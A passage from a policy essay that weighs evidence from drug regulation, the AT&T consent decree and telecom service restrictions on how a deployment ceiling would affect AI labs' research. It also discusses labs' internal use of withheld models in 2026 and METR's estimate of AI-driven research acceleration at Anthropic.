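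If the same relationship held under a ceiling, a 20% smaller market would lead to about two-thirds fewer new products, which is hard to believe. When one category of drugs becomes less attractive, a company can move its chemists to another, so the comparison counts research that has moved as well as research that has stopped. A ceiling on every lab would shrink the whole public market, leaving labs fewer other products to move to, and total research would probably fall by much less than the drug figure implies.

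Vaccines provide a more direct test because government policies changed the size of the market. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) found that policies encouraging people to use existing vaccines were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. Some of the extra research was of little use to society, but for one disease the new research brought greater benefits than getting more people to take the existing vaccine.

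*Health Policy and Technological Change*, an earlier version of Finkelstein's study, found that companies responded with more clinical trials, which come late in development, but found no detectable increase in pre-clinical trials or patent filings. Companies apparently finished and tested vaccines they already knew how to make rather than starting to look for fundamentally new ones. If labs behave the same way, a ceiling would reduce work on finishing products more than it would reduce basic research into better models.

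But a vaccine maker pays for human trials after it has a candidate, whereas an AI lab has to pay for a training run before it has anything to submit. A training run is closer to laboratory research in its purpose but more like a clinical trial in its cost. The cost is probably the better guide, because a lab's sensitivity to a ceiling depends on how much of that cost sales have to cover. On that view, a lab's spending on large training runs would depend on expected sales, while its spending on cheap experiments with new algorithms might not.

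The working paper also found that an extra dollar of annual revenue for a vaccine was associated with 5 to 6 cents of extra investment in developing it. Anthropic spent about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on research computing in the first half of 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's is an average and the vaccine figure is a response to additional revenue, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a frontier lab's research would be more sensitive to lost sales than vaccine development is.

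Total sales matter more to drug research than any one restriction on them. China negotiates lower prices for new drugs and in return covers them under public insurance, so companies earn less per patient but treat more patients. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, compared trials of new drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy didn't affect. They found that the policy added 0.56 trials a year for each disease. An AI rule that closed one market to a lab and guaranteed it another might likewise leave the lab's research intact.

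The American scheme has no such exchange. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, can negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs. The lower prices can begin about nine years after approval for most pills but only after about thirteen for biologics, which are drugs made from living cells. A company that could treat a disease either way now has a reason to choose the biologic. The first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026, and most of the drugs companies have chosen since the law passed are still in development.

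Companies also care about how much of the market they can keep. *Peltzman Revisited* studies a 2017 change that made it easier to sell generic drugs in the United States. It estimates that the resulting competition discouraged some innovation, but that cheaper drugs were worth more to consumers than the lost innovation. Price competition at a capability limit might similarly give the public cheaper models while reducing the income that pays for labs' research.

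### Approval as a certificate of quality

Approval can also increase sales. If patients and doctors can't tell a good drug from a useless one, they will pay less for all of them, and a company that has developed a good drug may be unable to earn back its costs. A trustworthy regulator solves this problem by keeping useless drugs off the market. The legal scholar Ariel Katz and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter have both argued on similar grounds that drug regulation can support innovation as well as hinder it.

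Some evidence for this comes from medical devices, which face less testing before sale in Europe than in the United States. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* finds patterns suggesting that buyers learn something valuable from the stricter American tests. It estimates that American policy is about right and that Europe would gain from more testing. In an earlier version of the paper, the model shows that "risk shuts down the market" if regulators require no testing.

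The 1962 amendments required proof that drugs worked, which made them a large experiment in certification. Grabowski and colleagues' figures give little support to the idea that certification increases demand for new drugs. A new drug earned an average of $1.7 million a year in its first three years if it came out between 1957 and 1961, and $3.2 million if it came out between 1967 and 1971. But the whole drug market was growing, and the average new drug's share of sales fell slightly. New drugs' combined share fell from 20% to 5.5%. These figures don't rule out that stricter approval made people more willing to buy drugs in general, including old ones. If it did, part of the benefit went to companies that had already finished their research.

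Loosening the rules has helped innovation in at least some cases. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied types of medical device that the FDA released from strict approval. After the change, companies produced more and better new technology, and the gains were greatest among small and inexperienced firms. Serious injuries and other severe events did not become more common, and they declined for mature technologies. Rogers thinks product standards and the threat of lawsuits replaced the review. For these devices, at least, the burden of approval seems to have outweighed its value as a certificate.

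An approval rule for AI might help labs sell to cautious customers such as hospitals and banks. If a certificate raised S in the earlier example from 14 to 17.5, a lab with N = 3 would train at any chance of refusal below 0.6 instead of 0.5. But Anthropic's sales have grown quickly without any official certificate, so distrust isn't keeping most buyers away. The government's tests are also for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, so a hospital would learn little from them about whether a model reads scans accurately.

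The FDA is more likely to approve a drug if it works better, whereas a capability threshold would block a model for being too capable. Passing the threshold therefore wouldn't certify a model's quality, and the customers who most wanted quality would be unable to buy the best models.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug company can do almost nothing with a drug that it can't sell. The drug doesn't help invent the next one, beyond what the company learned by making it, so N is close to zero. With the earlier cost of 10 and sales of 14, the company gives up once the chance of refusal passes 0.29, compared with 0.71 for the lab with N at 6. Evidence from drugs therefore overstates how much a ceiling would slow a lab, and the error grows as models get better at research.

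For the same reason, none of these studies can test whether a ceiling would shift AI labs' work toward internal use. When approval became slower or more expensive, drug companies turned to quicker products, and American firms more often launched drugs in Britain first. They couldn't keep a drug and use it themselves. The pharmaceutical record therefore shows that a ceiling would slow capability work only if AI labs don't have that option either.

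The 1962 amendments also went further than a deployment ceiling. A company has to give a drug to people to find out whether it works, and the FDA controls those trials, so it regulates part of the research itself. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring labs to get permission before using a new model internally. The draft SAFE AI Act, under which evaluators test models before internal use, comes closer to this than the MONITOR Act does. Grabowski and colleagues found that the amendments at least doubled the cost of a new drug, but they couldn't separate the effect of controlling trials from that of controlling sales, so their finding is a poor guide to what a limit on sales alone would do.

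The drug evidence probably understates the effect in one respect. A successful drug may sell under patent for ten years or more, so a three-month delay costs its maker at most a few percent of the drug's sales. At the rate given earlier, a twelfth of sales per month, the same delay would cost a lab a quarter of a model's sales if its rivals faced no delay. The cancer estimate of 2% to 6% would then be too low, at least for a lab that depended on those sales.

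Regulators and economists can also see far more of drug research than of AI research. A company must tell the FDA its plans before giving a new drug to anyone, and Budish and colleagues could count cancer trials because a public registry lists them. Companies also disclose compounds in patents years before selling them. If a ceiling applied only to public deployment, a regulator might never learn of a model that a lab built just for its own use.

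## What service restrictions did to telecom investment

Telephone companies, unlike drug companies, can use inventions they are not allowed to sell. For much of the twentieth century, American courts and regulators limited the businesses these companies could enter but left them free to do research and use the results in their own networks. Telecommunications is therefore a better test than drug approval of whether a ceiling on public deployment shifts a firm's work toward internal use. A restriction on sales can make a firm invest less, introduce a service later, or invest in something else. Most studies measure only one of these effects, and a long delay does not by itself show that a firm spent less on research.

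### The 1956 consent decree

In January 1949 the US government sued American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), which owned the Bell System. Bell Laboratories did the research, a subsidiary called Western Electric made the equipment, and local operating companies bought it and ran the telephone service. The government alleged that this arrangement shut out other equipment makers. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies.

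AT&T avoided a breakup, and a congressional inquiry blamed this partly on lobbying by the Defense Department, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Bell Labs had helped invent the Allies' radar during the war and was running the Sandia laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons. On 24 January 1956 the government and AT&T settled through a consent decree, a court order that both had agreed to. It limited which businesses Bell could be in and made the company license its patents, and these two terms had very different effects.

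In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.* (Biunno, 1981), the federal court that had issued the decree later summarized its business limits. AT&T could provide only common carrier communications, which are services such as telephone calls that a company offers to everyone at regulated rates. Western Electric could manufacture only the types of equipment that Bell companies used to provide those services. Bell could therefore put computers in its own network but couldn't enter the general computer business.

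Some of the exceptions were small, such as advertising in telephone directories and making an artificial larynx. Another let AT&T run experiments to test or develop new communications services. The broadest let AT&T supply the federal government with any services or facilities, and let Western Electric make equipment for the government or do any other business on its behalf. So the decree kept Bell out of most commercial markets outside telephony but did not restrict its military work.

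The limits became harder to apply as technology changed. By 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, wanted AT&T to sell computer-based services and customers' equipment through a separate subsidiary. The Justice Department argued that the decree forbade this, and AT&T asked the court to decide. Judge Biunno ruled that it could go ahead. He said, for example, that AT&T could offer a smoke alarm that called the fire station over the telephone network, because that would be a communications product, but perhaps not one that only made a noise. A ceiling that distinguishes public deployment from other uses of an AI model would probably also need such rulings, and much sooner than 25 years after it began.

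### What Bell did with its research

Bell Labs kept inventing things that AT&T couldn't sell. It had produced the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954, before the decree. Afterward it produced the laser and, in 1969, the Unix operating system, although AT&T was still barred from the computer business.

The laboratory also kept growing. The table uses figures that Watzinger and colleagues collected from a history of the company.

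| Year | Bell operating revenue | Bell Labs staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $3.2 billion | 6,000 | 1,875 |
| 1955 | $5.3 billion | 10,000 | 1,887 |
| 1960 | $7.3 billion | 12,000 | 1,644 |
| 1965 | $11 billion | 15,000 | 1,364 |

The staff grew as fast as revenue before the decree and more slowly afterwards. AT&T's reported research spending stayed at about 0.5% of revenue from 1949 to 1960, so the slowdown may only mean that researchers became more expensive, though the reports may leave out parts of Bell Labs and Western Electric. Watzinger and colleagues also estimated how many patents Bell would have filed if it had kept its earlier share of each field, and the actual number was a little lower on average. Research evidently didn't shrink, but it might have grown faster without the decree.

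The change in what Bell worked on was clearer. A larger share of its new patents concerned telecommunications equipment, its only remaining commercial business. It also did less to develop its older inventions. By the study's estimates, Bell's new patents cited its own earlier ones about 30% less often from 1955 to 1960 than they otherwise would have. No other company was similar enough to Bell to serve as a control for its overall research, so the shift toward telecommunications may have had other causes, but one would expect such a shift from the business limits.

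Much of this research reached the public as better telephone service. Biunno described how Bell used computers to carry signals inside its network and to keep its accounts and records. He read the decree as allowing Western Electric to make electronic exchanges and optical fiber, neither of which it had made in 1956. This is the closest parallel in telecommunications to internal deployment. A lab under a ceiling could similarly use a withheld model to improve the products it was still allowed to sell, and its customers would benefit without using the model.

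Internal use has limits, though. A 1934 FCC investigation found that even with a national telephone network, Bell was using only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

### Free patents and innovation elsewhere

The other part of the decree made 7,820 Bell patents, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force, free to almost any company that wanted them. Companies could license later patents at reasonable royalties. The decree excluded General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse from the free licensing because they already had agreements to exchange patents with Bell.

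Watzinger and colleagues tested whether this helped other inventors by comparing Bell's older patents with equally cited patents from the same year and technical field. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they would have without the decree. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, while those by large, established companies rose by only about 6%. The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications, and the published version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) reports the same finding. Within the industry, Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so competitors had little use for a free patent.

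The business limits might have contributed to this increase, because they assured start-ups in other industries that Bell would not compete with them. One of the study's checks suggests that the licenses mattered more. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse also gained from Bell's absence but already had access to its patents, and they didn't cite those patents more after the decree. This evidence is only moderately strong, because large companies in general responded weakly to the decree.

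The burst of innovation after 1956 is therefore poor support for the idea that restricting a dominant firm's sales encourages innovation. Outsiders gained because the decree gave them Bell's inventions. A deployment ceiling would do almost the reverse by keeping a lab's best model from outsiders.

Bell also adjusted to the decree before it took effect. Only patents issued before the settlement would become free, and Bell seems to have known this by the first half of 1955. Its pending applications then began taking longer than other companies' to be granted. AI labs would have a similar reason to rush or delay releases around the date a ceiling took effect.

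### Years without voice mail and mobile phones

Later restrictions delayed particular services. Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) estimated what two of these delays cost consumers. In 1981 AT&T asked the FCC for permission to offer voice mail as part of its telephone service. The FCC refused because it feared that AT&T would charge some of the cost to ordinary telephone customers. AT&T could have offered voice mail through a separate system, but said that the redesign would take three years and cost much more. The settlement that broke up AT&T, the *Modification of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982), then barred the newly independent local companies from offering information services, including voice mail.

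The FCC expected other companies to provide voice mail to households and small businesses, but none did. The court and the FCC relaxed their rules in 1988, and the local companies introduced the service in 1990. Hausman attributes five to seven years of the delay to the restrictions.

Hausman valued voice mail by estimating how much more customers would have paid for it than they did. On his most cautious assumption, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and reaches zero at about $13 a month. The actual price was about $8, so the average customer got a service worth $2.50 a month more than it cost. For 16 million customers, that comes to $480 million a year. His preferred estimate, which assumes that some customers would have paid far more, is $1.27 billion.

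The delay in mobile phone service caused a much larger loss. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but the FCC couldn't decide whether to license AT&T, its competitors or both, and service didn't start in the United States until 1983. Scandinavia and Japan had it earlier, using equipment that Bell Labs had invented. Hausman estimates that mobile service was worth between $24 billion and $50 billion a year to consumers by the mid-1990s, and that the delay cost them close to $100 billion in total.

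Two economists commented on the paper. Ariel Pakes had doubts about the statistical model but found the lower estimates convincing. Gregory Rosston, then at the FCC, thought Hausman had made early mobile phones look too attractive. Hausman assumed prices would have been 50% higher if service had started sooner, but a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Spread over three years, $2,600 is about $72 a month, more than the average customer's monthly bill in 1996. Rosston also pointed out that the FCC's plan from 1974 and 1975 would have given each market a single operator, whereas the delay led to two competing operators.

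Hausman's figures measure what consumers lost, not how much investment the delays prevented. Around the time of its breakup, AT&T expected mobile phones to have about 1 million subscribers in 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. Based on its forecast, AT&T would have expected to lose very little from the delay, so it had little reason to change its research. A lab that similarly underestimated demand for a withheld model would hardly cut its spending, even if the public was missing a great deal.

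Pakes noted a further cost that Hausman didn't estimate: a company that expects long delays may never develop the next service at all.

### Fewer services as well as later ones

James Prieger tried to measure that loss in *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* (2002). He studied FCC rules on advanced services, under which companies could do research more freely than they could sell the results. According to an FCC notice (1995), for example, the Bell companies could continue research, planning and technical trials of "enhanced" services (those that process information, such as voice mail), but they had to file a plan with the FCC for each new one.

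Prieger used a period when the rules were lighter as an experiment. His model estimates how many services companies would create and then how long each would wait for approval. Companies created 60% to 99% more services during that period than the model predicts under the stricter rules, which means the stricter rules reduced the number created by 38% to 50%. Without the regulation, customers would have been offered 62% more services over the whole study period.

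Part of the increase may have been temporary, because companies that expected the strict rules to return had good reason to release planned services early. Prieger also counted services rather than research spending, and a company can design a new calling feature without inventing much.

His study of Indiana, *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, found an even larger effect. When the state gave up rate-of-return regulation, which sets a company's prices to give it a fixed return on its investment, the telephone company created new services at three times the old rate and approval delays nearly disappeared. Prieger's model predicts that the company would have introduced 12 times as many services if the new system had been in place throughout. Since creation only tripled, much of that difference must come from shorter approval delays. But this was one company in one state, and its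 profit incentives changed along with the approval process.

The two studies suggest that restrictions on sale lead firms to develop fewer products, not just to release the same ones later. For AI, the effect would probably fall mainly on applications and features. The studies are weaker evidence about the large training runs those products depend on.

### Sharing a network with rivals

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, at prices that regulators set if the companies couldn't agree. Unlike a service restriction, this requirement let the owner sell whatever it liked, but the owner couldn't keep all the profit from a successful investment.

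Pindyck (2004), in *Mandatory Unbundling and Irreversible Investment in Telecom Networks*, argued that these prices were too low for two reasons. First, regulators based them on the current cost of building an efficient network, so a company that had paid $1 million for a telephone switch that later cost $800,000 could charge rent only on the lower figure. Second, competitors had, in effect, a free option, because they could lease equipment when business was good and stop when it was bad, while the owner had paid for it either way.

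Suppose a network costs 100 and is equally likely to earn 160 or 60. The average is 110, so the company builds it. Now suppose rivals can lease the network at cost and do so only in the good case, leaving the owner with 100. The owner then earns 80 on average and doesn't build. Hausman made the same argument and calculated that regulators should more than triple the part of the lease price that covers investment. Pakes thought the rules probably would discourage innovation, but this calculation didn't persuade him because it left out how companies and regulators would respond to each other. Pindyck's later paper, *Pricing Capital Under Mandatory Unbundling and Facilities Sharing*, shows how regulators could adjust lease prices to pay owners for the rivals' option to lease only in the good case.

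Much of this debate was between paid experts. Verizon, which owned local networks, commissioned Pindyck's study, and Hausman had testified for the local companies. AT&T, by then a long-distance company that wanted to lease local lines, hired economists who argued the opposite.

The best-known European evidence comes from a 2012 study by Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller, which covered more than 70 telephone companies in 20 countries over ten years. They found that stronger access rules reduced investment by established companies and by individual entrants, although entrants as a group invested more. They also found that regulators tended to tighten the rules after established companies had invested. This makes cause and effect hard to separate, and they used statistical methods to try to do so. The pattern also gives companies reason to fear that success will bring stricter rules. An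 AI lab might have the same fear if regulators could lower a capability threshold after it had paid for a stronger model.

Supporters of sharing hoped that entrants would lease networks at first and build their own later. *Irrational Expectations* casts doubt on this "stepping stone" argument with case studies of what companies did when regulators removed a sharing duty. In one case, entrants' investment changed abruptly around the date of removal, which suggests that it had depended on the rule.

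Like network sharing, a capability threshold takes away the best outcomes and leaves the bad ones. In the basic model of a lab, a training run costs 10, internal use is worth 3, and public sales are worth 14. Suppose 14 is the average of two equally likely outcomes, a strong model that would earn 20 and a weak one that would earn 8. If a regulator blocked half of all models at random, the lab would expect 3 + 7 = 10 and break even. If a threshold blocked only the strong model, the lab would expect 3 + 4 = 7 and wouldn't train. The earlier calculation therefore understates how much a threshold would discourage a lab that needs public sales, at least if the lab can't predict how capable its model will be. But the strong model is also the most useful in house, so the threshold gives the lab more reason to shift toward internal use.

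### Net neutrality and fiber

Net neutrality rules limit services more directly, by stopping internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites and from charging websites for faster delivery. Providers can build any network they want but can't sell every service it could support.

In a 2023 study of 32 mostly rich countries, Wolfgang Briglauer and three co-authors found that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fiber networks by more than a fifth. However, the European Union's members all came under common rules in 2016, so anything else that affected European providers around then could distort the comparison. Christopher Hooton, who had worked for a trade association of internet companies, found that American rule changes in 2010 and 2015 had no effect on telecommunications investment.

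Hooton looked at the industry's investment more broadly, so the two findings are compatible if providers moved money from fiber to other equipment. American providers may also have ignored the rules because they didn't expect them to last. The FCC adopted strict rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025. A fiber network lasts for decades, so a rule that the next administration may reverse has little effect on its value. A temporary deployment ceiling might likewise affect data centers little and training runs more.

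### How closely Bell resembles an AI lab

Bell could afford research it had no direct way to sell because most of its customers had no other telephone company to turn to, and regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return. Watzinger and colleagues think this is the main reason the decree did so little to reduce Bell's research. A specialist AI lab has no such guarantee. Google is closer to Bell because it has other income, but it still has competitors and no regulator guarantees its profits.

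A lab also has stronger reasons than Bell did to continue its internal work. Bell had no rival that might overtake it if it paused research for a few months, and an electronic exchange did little to help design the next one. A lab that could pay for its work under a ceiling may therefore turn to internal use more strongly than Bell's shift toward telecommunications suggests. But a specialist lab would probably find it harder to pay for that work than Bell's steady research budget suggests.

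Outsiders could see far more of Bell's internal work than they would see of an AI lab's. The decree let the Justice Department inspect Bell's books, interview its staff and demand written reports. Bell's patents were public, and the company had to give American licensees manufacturing drawings and specifications for a reasonable fee. A rule that limited only public deployment would impose none of these duties on a lab.

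## What labs did with the models they held back in 2026

In 2026, three frontier models stayed off the public market for a time. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos by choice, and the US government put an export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These episodes are the closest thing so far to a trial of a deployment ceiling, though nobody designed them as one.

### Claude Mythos inside Anthropic

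Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic had still not released the model to the public about four months later, and argues that the danger was too small to justify the wait. Anthropic's staff had access, as did the organisations in Project Glasswing, which used the model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the project's first weeks. Defenders then had more trouble repairing flaws than finding them, which is an argument for giving them a longer head start than Anthropic may have planned.

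Anthropic immediately used Mythos for its own research. In March it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as they would have without AI. In May Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In the second quarter a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold.

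Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, took the claimed fourfold productivity gain to mean that Mythos was as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, and judged a gain of that size very unlikely. The poll was about output on people's existing projects. A fourfold gain there is a weaker claim, because a researcher can produce four times as much code without making four times as much progress.

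The poll's bigger problem for judging a ceiling is that it compared Mythos with no AI. Anthropic's researchers already had Claude Opus 4.6, so the value of having Mythos in house (N in the earlier model) is what it added beyond Opus. One of two Anthropic tests that compare models measures how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

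The other test used 129 moments at which an Anthropic researcher had chosen a bad next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model being tested had chosen better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the result doesn't mean that Mythos has better judgment than the company's researchers. It does suggest that Mythos was modestly better than its predecessors at deciding what to do and enormously better at carrying out a well-defined task.

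Anthropic also kept training successors to Mythos after holding it back from the public. A chart of Anthropic's models by the evaluation group METR includes several internal versions that followed the first Mythos, the last of them in late September.

### The restrictions on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

The government had both restrictions in place by late June. Fable is roughly the public counterpart of Mythos, and Patel treats it as such when he argues that Anthropic should use Mythos for research only if Fable is on public sale. The export control was meant to delay Fable's deployment. Anthropic had to roll the model back temporarily, so some customers lost access to it.

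The AI Futures note says the export control may also have delayed Anthropic's internal use of Fable, though not its development. An export control can have that effect because American rules may treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export, even inside the United States. If so, the Fable order was broader than a deployment ceiling, because it temporarily restricted what some of Anthropic's researchers could do.

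Less is known about GPT-5.6. The government restricted its public deployment, but there is no sign that OpenAI's own researchers lost access, and their work certainly continued. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were using coding agents throughout the day and that total use was growing rapidly. It also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

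Both companies soon released other models to the public. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The public therefore waited at most eight and a half months for a model at least as good as the first Mythos, and probably much less, since the original Fable came out earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, less than five months after the note described the restriction on GPT-5.6.

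### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

The best evidence on how fast research went inside Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

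METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the index on which Fable 5.2 set its record. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The table compares this figure with other estimates. They cover somewhat different periods and use different evidence.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
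|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, late September | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's document on a later Claude Haiku model | about 1.7 |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |

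The Opus and Haiku figures come from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and the last row comes from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed 2.

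The figure of 1.4 fits least well with the claim that research at Anthropic has doubled in speed. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR's overall estimate is still about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

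Including internal models changes the estimate considerably. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. With the internal models included, the faster rate continues after the jump. A regulator who followed only public releases could have misjudged the pace of research, even if the company did not try to mislead anyone.

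METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the explanation. If the 80% is right and the causes are additive, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed. METR's reasons are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

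#### What a doubling implies about research staff

AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than it speeds up overall progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as usual to double the total. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because nobody is sure how much of the speedup comes from AI.

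Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, progress rises with the square root of each, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Researchers need still more help to keep up that pace as they use up the easy ideas, so Cotra estimates that it would take roughly 10 times as much labor today. Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models.

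Her model can also be used to compare two ways a ceiling could help research, through the chips it frees and through the work of the model kept in house. In the earlier calculation for Anthropic, cutting service to customers by a third freed enough chips to increase research computing by 12%. If all of that went to experiments, algorithms would improve only about 6% faster, while multiplying labor by ten would make them improve about three times as fast. So the main benefit of keeping a model in house comes from the work it does there, and the lab gets that benefit whether or not it also sells the model.

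METR's evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers, and Lorica cautions that it may not apply to messier work. The two tests of Mythos suggest that Anthropic's models have improved more at tasks with clear answers than at deciding what to investigate. If so, AECI could overstate how much more valuable the models have become as researchers.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when overall progress runs at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks, from her reading of the assessment, that Anthropic already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the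 models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The gap between internal and public models

In *If it's not safe for the public*, published on 24 November, Brinton used METR's chart to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one for each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 if one includes the time when Anthropic had rolled Fable back. Based on this gap, Brinton proposes limiting labs to publicly released models in their own research.

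The rollback added only 0.4 points to the average gap over seven months. That is equivalent to the gap being 4 points wider for about three weeks, although Brinton's rounding makes this very approximate. Most of the gap existed regardless of the rollback, because Anthropic was using models it had not yet released.

In September Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its own version of the index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point lead is a little over four months of progress, and at 1.9 times that rate it is a little over two. The conversion is rough because the two versions of the index may not share a scale, but a lead of two to four months is much shorter than the wait for Mythos suggests. An average can hide a wait that long, because the gap opens whenever a new internal model arrives and closes when a comparable one goes on sale.

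Brinton's measure omits several things that would make the gap larger. METR's chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so any earlier use by a small team doesn't count. His period also ends in September, before Anthropic's research model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. And the index compares only the models, but a lab can also run its model on far more computing power than any customer buys. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts that difference at something like 10,000 times. That figure is loose, but a lab running thousands of copies of last month's public model could still be far ahead of its customers.

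However, the calculation does not account for the Project Glasswing partners' access to something better than the public models, which made the gap smaller for them.

### Research agents at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published a second report called *Research acceleration* on 18 November, with more detail on what its agents could and could not do. Without help, the agents completed 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how uneven the results were. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of difficult coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of agents in a day.

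The success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months. The rate of research did not necessarily double, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and someone still has to identify the wrong answers, which are about half of the total. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported an earlier measure, by which agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work. OpenAI cautioned that research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such figures. Its staff still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

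The agents are worst at the coding that would help OpenAI serve customers. If that remains true, a lab that wants to make full use of its agents has some reason to put them on research and leave product engineering to people.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

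The two statements may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps to build its successors, which is much less than AI doing the research with little human work. AI can contribute a great deal while progress continues at its usual speed. Progress may also have sped up between the two statements. The companies' figures can't settle the matter because each company measures its own work in its own way. For the same reason, comparing Anthropic's 1.9 with Google's steady rate doesn't show that holding a model back speeds up research.

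### Staff doubts and pauses in training

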